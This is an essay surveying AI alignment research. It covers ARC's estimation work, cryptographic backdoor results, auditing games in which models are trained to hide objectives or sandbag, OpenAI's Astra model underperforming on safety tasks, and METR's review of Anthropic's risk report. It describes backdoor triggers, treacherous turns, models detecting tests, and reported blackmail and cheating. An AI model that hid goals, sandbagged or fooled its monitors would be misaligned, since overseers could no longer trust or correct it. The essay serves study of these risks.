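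The Center had earlier tried to estimate how often small language models, transformers with one to four layers, would produce a particular rare word. Jacob Hilton, who leads much of its research, described the work in an October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*. Methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling. However, the method closest to the Center's programme, which fits a distribution to the model's activations and extends it into the tail, did worse than importance sampling. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare word, tests those more often, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. It works well when the search can find such inputs, which may not be possible with a deceptive model.

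The Alignment Research Center still has trouble with trained networks, even tiny ones. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. One model has 432 parameters and picks out the second-largest of ten numbers, and the Center would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on it. Leading models have billions of times as many parameters. The random-network results are real progress on estimation, but a method that cannot yet handle 432 trained parameters is weak evidence that anyone will be able to estimate a language model's chance of causing a catastrophe.

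### What cryptography rules out

Christiano's method is to keep going until somebody finds a fundamental obstruction. Cryptography provides the best candidates.

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when it receives a secret trigger. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers proved that whoever trains a model can add a backdoor that nobody could find by running it. The altered model checks whether small details of its input form a valid digital signature, and misbehaves only if they do. Anyone who could find such an input without the secret key could also forge signatures. For one simple kind of network, the cryptographers hid a backdoor even from people who could read all the weights.

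The Alignment Research Center studied how to defend against backdoors in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The paper models this as a game in which an attacker receives a random trigger and alters a function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger and the same answer almost everywhere else. The defender must then recognise the trigger when it arrives. The defender can do this quickly if the function comes from a class that a program could quickly learn from examples. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, defence is easier than learning. But if programs can be scrambled in a certain way, no fast method of defence always works for circuits in general.

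| Result | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|
| Nobody can find some backdoors by running the model | Some digital signatures are impossible to forge in practice |
| Nobody can find some backdoors by reading the weights of one simple kind of network | A problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, is hard |
| No fast defence works for all circuits of moderate size | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

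One-way functions are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation would scramble a program so that, as Winer describes it, no fast method could extract anything from the code beyond what the program does. Most cryptographers believe that both exist, though nobody has proved it.

If they hold, no method can reliably explain every finished network from its weights alone. The Center proposes monitoring the training. Anyone who plants a signature-based backdoor has to put the signature check into the weights at some point, and an explanation built during training could record this. Winer thinks detectors need such monitoring to withstand an adversary. The proofs do not rule out monitoring, because they concern a defender who receives only the finished model, but they also do not show that monitoring would be enough.

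### The no-coincidence conjecture

Watching the training is useful only if there is an explanation to find. The Center expects one because of a principle associated with the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence normally has a reason. For example, simple estimates suggest that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. If the pairs stopped at some point, mathematicians would expect to find some structure in the primes that explained why.

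The Center's computational no-coincidence conjecture is a precise version of this idea. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into another string of the same length and never give two different inputs the same output. A circuit has the special property if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit where none do should have some structure that explains why.

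According to the conjecture, there is a fast algorithm that reads a circuit together with a fairly short explanation and accepts or rejects it. Every circuit with the property has an explanation that makes the algorithm accept, while at least 99% of random circuits have none. The explanation does not have to be a proof, because the algorithm is allowed to be wrong about a few circuits.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and refuting it would be at least as hard as proving that P ≠ NP. This is because if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could check the property directly, without an explanation. The conjecture could therefore be false and remain unrefuted for a very long time, which makes it a poor source of the obstruction that Christiano's method requires.

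*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes testing such a conjecture on a simpler case, wide random networks. If the rule applied at each unit has an average output of zero, the network's outputs are nearly independent of one another, which makes it easier to say what would count as a coincidence. Even if the conjecture is true, it would imply only that explanations exist and that a computer can check them, not that there is a practical way to find them.

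### From an estimate to a safer model

Winer describes how developers would use the finished method:

1. They monitor training for new structure in the weights.
2. They turn this structure into an explanation that the estimator can use.
3. They combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will meet, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
4. They train the model to lower the estimate.

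Ordinary training can correct only the mistakes that occur in its examples. If a model would sabotage its developers in one situation in a billion, that situation will probably never come up in training. An estimator might detect the possibility from the weights, and training could then make the sabotage less likely before it had ever occurred. Wu and colleagues have shown that training on mechanistic estimates is possible in a very simple case. They trained a network with layers of eight units to imitate a random network with layers of 16, and the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

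Training a model against an estimate is also risky, because gradient descent will exploit any flaw in the estimator, just as it exploits a judge that can be fooled. The explanation would have to stay accurate as the model changed in response to it.

Another problem is specifying the inputs. Researchers can stipulate Gaussian inputs for a random network, but nobody can write down the distribution of requests to a chatbot. The Center proposes learning about the world from samples and about the model from its mechanism. Winer's reason is that training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, while nothing has optimised the world's facts that way unless somebody has tampered with the data.

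A former researcher at the Center gave an example of how this could go wrong. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, they occur together with a probability of:

(2 / 10,000)³ = 8 in a trillion

If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The right answer depends on how people write and may not be anywhere in the model. The Center has replied that the estimator needs information about such a connection only if the model contains it. That might be enough to catch a model that is deliberately waiting for a certain kind of prompt. It helps less with accidental failures, because a model may contain no information about how often it will receive the prompts that trigger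 them.

In 2025 the Center's researchers thought they might also have to accept some facts about computation as brute facts, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. This was dangerous because they might also have accepted "the model tells the truth" as a brute fact. Christiano says they now expect to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to learn from data only the facts about its inputs. The new position is far more ambitious but also easier to test, because if nobody can explain a chess network playing a known opponent, the messiness of the real world can't be the reason.

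Even an accurate estimate would miss some triggers. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, published as a factoring challenge, that is the product of two large primes. A model could behave well until someone shows it those primes, and then attempt a coup. There are about 10³⁰⁵ primes of the right size, so the trigger would be extremely unlikely under any distribution that developers could sample from, and training would do almost nothing to remove the plan. The Center wants to allow distributions that describe such inputs even if no one can produce them, but it has not worked out how.

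It also has no formal description of a catastrophe. A detector made of AI models can make mistakes, and a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it. The Center's planned remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would use an explanation of why the model normally passes the detector to flag cases in which it passes for some other reason. If A(x) is 1 for such a case and 0 otherwise, developers would train the model to lower:

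E[max(C(M(x)), A(x))]

In Christiano's example of the guarded diamond, a faked video would get past C but not past A. Winer says that nobody has turned this into an exact mathematical claim, and does not think anyone at the Center can explain in detail how it would work. The researchers have paused most of this work while they try to explain ordinary good performance.

Winer thinks the most neglected part of the programme is choosing what to align a model to. One idea is an AI that keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement, without influencing that judgement. A reader of Christiano's plans objected that studying a network's computation cannot settle what its user meant or which consequences matter. The objection is correct, but a method that could detect only clear disasters, such as a coup or the sabotage of a later model's training, would still prevent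 many of the outcomes that worry both Christiano and MIRI.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano, who had earlier led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, returned to the Center as executive director in 2026. He planned to spend most of the next six months on this research. Hilton stayed as vice president of research.

Christiano thinks the plan depends mainly on two claims. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he puts at below 50%. If the second claim is true, developers could use gradient descent to find explanations as they use it to find capable networks. He is somewhat encouraged that mathematicians have explained thousands of surprising patterns they found by hand. But mathematicians often notice a pattern centuries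 before anyone explains it, while gradient descent finds a new model in months.

He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, in line with what he told BetaKit. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks few other projects are as promising for their size. These figures are far from a promise of a solution, but they may well be too high because they are guesses by the person running the project.

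There may be little time. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimates about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. If the Center's approach fails, he believes there is a good chance of finding out within six to 12 months. The Center is also trying to hand as much of its research as possible to AI systems, which would help most if it could trust their answers.

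### Whose view success would support

If the Center succeeds, developers will be able to align the networks that gradient descent produces without redesigning them, as Christiano set out to do in 2016. They would not have to divide a network into parts that people understand or put its planning at the top level, and they would understand its reasoning no better than they do now.

MIRI could also claim some credit, because its researchers wanted an account of why an AI acts as it does, and the Center is trying to produce a complete one. Christiano has moved closer to their view. He now thinks that our inability to understand neural networks is at the root of the alignment problem, and that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding compared with inventing new methods.

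People would still have to understand the estimator, even if they could not read the explanations it used. They could check its estimates against sampling for common events and, with enough computation, for moderately rare ones. Wu and colleagues used about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages for their main tests. For a catastrophe too rare to sample, developers would have to rely on a theory of why the estimator works. They would be using an estimator that is principled, in Taylor's sense, to evaluate a messy system.

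This resembles Ngo's suggestion of aligning trained networks with a theory of intelligence, but the Center does not need such a theory. Its estimator would handle a plan to seize power like any other computation, by estimating its probability.

Failure would be harder to interpret, because it would show only that one ambitious way of understanding trained networks did not work in the time available. MIRI's claim that trained networks acquire the wrong goals would need other evidence. Christiano sees only a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, although he thinks people could still lose control by applying workable methods badly.

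## How anyone would know that an opaque system is aligned

No estimator yet works on a trained language model, so developers judge alignment mostly by watching what a model does. Good behaviour is encouraging, but developers would see it both from a system with the right goals and from one that will later make a treacherous turn, meaning that it behaves well only until it no longer has to.

Some researchers have become much more optimistic anyway. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can learn from repeated failures, because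 no new model will be far enough ahead of the others to take over. Yudkowsky still doubts there will be enough time for this.

How much good behaviour should change anyone's mind depends on how likely a misaligned system would be to behave the same way. Suppose someone thinks a system is 50% likely to be aligned, and expects an aligned system to pass a set of tests 99% of the time. If it passes, the new estimate is:

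if a misaligned system would pass half the time: 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50) = 66%

if a misaligned system would pass 95% of the time: 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%

Extra tests help only if a misaligned system sometimes reveals its misalignment when tested. A system that does so in 1% of tests has about a 5% chance of passing 300 of them, but one that recognises every test can pass any number. Current models reveal misalignment fairly often, which is how people found out about the blackmail and the cheating, so tests are reasonably informative about them. MIRI is worried about later models that may not reveal it.

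OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can test a model in every possible situation. It relies on fixed tests, records of real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. In one study, models that often reason about what a test is measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, since one might expect a model to behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use.

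This is mildly good news about current models. But OpenAI thinks the gap depends partly on what a model believes the test is for, which developers do not control. A model planning a treacherous turn would also behave well in ordinary use while it was too weak to gain anything by misbehaving.

### Three standards of evidence

In the discussion below Taylor's 2017 post, people disagreed about what it would take to know that a system was aligned.

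Vanessa Kosoy's standard for solving alignment was a mathematical theory that defines general AI and aligned AI, together with a proof that some specific algorithm is both. Kosoy would also accept a well-defined conjecture with a lot of evidence behind it, but nothing weaker except in "extreme despair". Kosoy called the choice between messy and principled AI a false dichotomy, because people might be able to prove the right things about either.

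Kosoy's reason was that nobody can predict in detail what a system much smarter than people will do. People cannot check its plans one by one, so they need to know in the abstract that it will not try to harm them. Kosoy could think of one case where they might know this without a theory of intelligence. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. If an AI ran entirely inside such a computation, and the decryption key was far away, it would be reasonable to call the AI safe, unless the cryptography was flawed or the AI exploited some unknown physics. But Kosoy thought it unlikely that an AI could be confined like this and still protect people from other AIs.

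A theorem that an algorithm is aligned would be only as good as its definitions. A computer can check every step of the proof, but not whether the definition of "aligned" matches what people want. Kosoy's fallback would give less assurance than a theorem, because a conjecture can be false even when there is a lot of evidence for it.

Christiano thought that an informal argument could be enough. He wrote that people have particular reasons to worry about AI, and could stop worrying if they built a system to which none of those reasons applied. The possibility of a treacherous turn makes some informal arguments unreliable, but in his view not all of them. A good argument would have to account for what training had optimised, and rule out that it had optimised the signs people use to judge the system in a way that made them misjudge it.

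His example was a system that people expect to be intelligent only because it imitates intelligent human behaviour. Kosoy replied that such a system would have human-level intelligence rather than superintelligence, and that the learning algorithm might subtly distort the values of the person it imitated. An AI that defended people against other AIs would also have to acquire and protect resources, something people fear an AI will do.

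Developers have since built something close to Christiano's example, because a model that has only learned to predict text is mostly an imitator. They then moved away from it by training models further, rewarding answers that graders like. The graders' approval is also much of the evidence that a model is aligned, so present models fail Christiano's standard as well as Kosoy's. This failure is consistent with Christiano's growing alarm.

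Another participant doubted that anyone would know in time. Nobody could say what an "aligned version" of an algorithm was, so researchers would not find out that they had failed until a treacherous turn. This participant expected the most powerful systems to be opaque agents with few constraints, good models of the world and many ways to act on it, and those properties seemed sufficient for a treacherous turn.

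Taylor answered that researchers would notice some failures much earlier. If they never made the idea of an aligned version more precise, they would know the project had failed. That is true, but it does not help with a method that only seems to work. A developer could train away every sign of bad goals that its tests can detect and still be unable to tell whether the goals remained.

### Looking for a planted goal

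In 2025, a researcher at Anthropic proposed a more hopeful plan called Bumpers. It assumes that if an early general AI is misaligned enough to do irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal the misalignment before that harm occurs, though perhaps only after the system is in use. Researchers can test a version of this assumption by planting a bad goal in a model and asking other people to find it.

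Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew users would not want that. They used invented documents to teach it about reward models' supposed preferences, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. The model then exploited five preferences they had left out of its later training, and new ones they introduced during testing, so it had learned something more general than a set of specific behaviours.

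Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. They used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. One team's failure is weak evidence about what outsiders can find, and the successful teams had a big advantage because the training data included documents that described the supposed preferences in plain language.

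Audits are harder when the investigators do not know whether there is anything to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained some models to sandbag, or perform below their ability on a test, and a blue team tried to distinguish them from models that were just weak. Neither methods that used only the models' answers nor simple methods that used their activations could do this consistently. Further training on the task reliably restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it could also improve the weak models, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would misclassify some of them.

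The results from 2026 are mixed. Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but two of the three lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on models trained to keep a secret.

Companies already rely on this kind of evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic published a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which concluded that the model probably had no unknown tendencies that would make it more dangerous. A company can support such a claim with capability tests, which check whether the model is able to fool the tests for bad behaviour, or with auditing games, which check whether those tests catch bad behaviour planted in similar models. In July, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that neither currently supports Anthropic's claim strongly.

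### How planted goals differ from natural ones

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden goal that they can describe in a sentence, because otherwise nobody could decide whether the auditors had found it. A goal that arises by itself may have no short description. The training data will not contain documents that explain it, and nobody has an answer to check the auditors' conclusion against. If the auditors find nothing, the model may be aligned, or they may have missed something.

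The goal that Marks and colleagues planted is also close to the one Christiano expects training to produce, which is to please whatever scores the model. Auditors can look for that goal because they have already thought of it. The strange goals that Soares expects would be harder to guess, so the auditing game is better evidence that people could catch the misalignment Christiano fears than that they could catch the kind Soares fears.

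Pan also suggests that a bad goal that arises naturally might survive training only if the model is good at hiding it, because training would otherwise keep correcting the model. Researchers who plant a goal can stop training once it is there, so the model never has to defend it against correction. Natural hidden goals may therefore be rarer than planted ones but better protected. However, a red team can deliberately make a planted goal hard to find, while a natural fault may be quite easy to see.

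OpenAI found one such fault in 2026. Its Astra model consistently did worse on safety and alignment tasks than on tasks that make AI more capable, as Pan discussed for Redwood Research in November. The red team had trained its sandbagging models to do nearly the same thing, but OpenAI did not describe Astra's fault as planted. Pan found the fault concerning but thought ambitious goals were unlikely to be the cause. OpenAI could notice it by comparing results on the two kinds of task, without a theory of the model's reasoning. Finding out why the model did this is harder, and Christiano and MIRI disagree about its motive.

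### What METR concluded

The most careful assessments of leading models now come from their developers, and outside evaluators sometimes review them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and which nobody has noticed, is very unlikely in the models it covers. It gives four grounds for this:

- experience with earlier models;
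- experiments with training deliberately designed to cause misalignment;
- the particular training that the models received;
- the results of tests for misalignment.

Anthropic judges that each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so it needs all four to reach "very unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they would not fail for the same reason. But a model that hid its goals well would do well on the tests, and earlier models that had hidden theirs would have left a misleadingly good record. The report lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

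METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

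METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's finding does not favour either side, because a weak model is fairly safe whatever its goals are. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers. Each entry is the chance that a model is misaligned, multiplied by the chance that a misaligned model would manage to cause a catastrophe.

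| Chance that the model is misaligned | Risk if it would succeed 0.1% of the time | Risk if it would succeed 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 45% |

In the middle column, the risk is low even for a model that is almost certainly misaligned. Soares could accept METR's conclusion without changing his mind, because he already thinks today's systems would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Christiano could accept it too, since he never expected current methods to be enough. The review would have favoured Christiano's side more if METR had found that alignment training was keeping the risk low, and MIRI's side more if METR had found a capable model pursuing a goal of its own.

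The finding is evidence against the view that existing assessments can settle the matter. The reassurance it offers may also not last. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR also found that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for this, so outsiders cannot judge it.

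### Tests that could separate the two sides

In 2018, Yudkowsky doubted that people who each had only a small piece of a problem could do hard intellectual work, and Christiano suggested experiments. The most useful experiments would use concrete tasks on which the two predict different results. Yudkowsky's example, inventing Hessian-free optimisation, could serve as one such task if researchers could find suitable workers. Language models already know calculus, so a fair test would need a model trained on text that did not include calculus.

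If many copies of that model worked out the method in steps that people could follow, the result would favour Christiano. If they failed, or succeeded only by searching for whatever people would approve of, it would favour Yudkowsky. The closest existing evidence slightly favours Yudkowsky, because Elasky and colleagues found that extra rounds of debate added nothing beyond a single critique. Even a clear success would show only that difficult work can be split up, and the copies could still have the wrong goals.

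A different test follows from Christiano's plan to find alignment recipes for one research programme after another. Taylor suggested watching whether researchers could define and solve the problem of controlling AI in a series of increasingly complex toy environments. The results would support Christiano's view if one recipe kept working on new kinds of system with little extra effort, and MIRI's if each new kind needed a new idea or good behaviour kept disappearing as systems changed.

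There is some evidence on both sides. Anthropic's safety training for chats did not carry over well to models that used tools, as MIRI would expect. But a few million words of ethical advice then repaired most of the measured damage, the kind of low overhead Christiano hoped for. The Alignment Research Center's estimates work on random networks but fail on tiny trained ones, so that method has not yet carried over from one kind of network to another. Researchers can know the right answer in a toy environment, but to judge whether a method had worked on a leading model, they would again need one of the standards that Kosoy and Christiano disagreed about.

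If Wei Dai was right that aligned AI would lose out for many messy reasons, Taylor expected researchers to see, within ten years, repeated failures that could amount to an obstruction. By then, they would have built aligned versions of a range of algorithms and have good reasons to believe that these versions would always be weaker than the originals.

The ten years end in early 2027, and by December 2026 researchers had found neither an obstruction like this nor a recipe for aligned systems that keep up with unaligned ones. Such a recipe would favour Christiano. An obstruction would favour MIRI's pessimism about messy AI, although Christiano would count it as a success for his way of doing research.

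This outcome fits Dai's doubt that a solution and an obstruction were the only possibilities. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone compared aligned and unaligned versions of one algorithm after another, as Taylor described. Companies instead trained larger and larger networks of much the same kind and added safety training, and those networks are still the most capable in the world. Since nobody can show that the safety training made them aligned in Taylor's sense, nobody knows how an aligned version would have compared with them.
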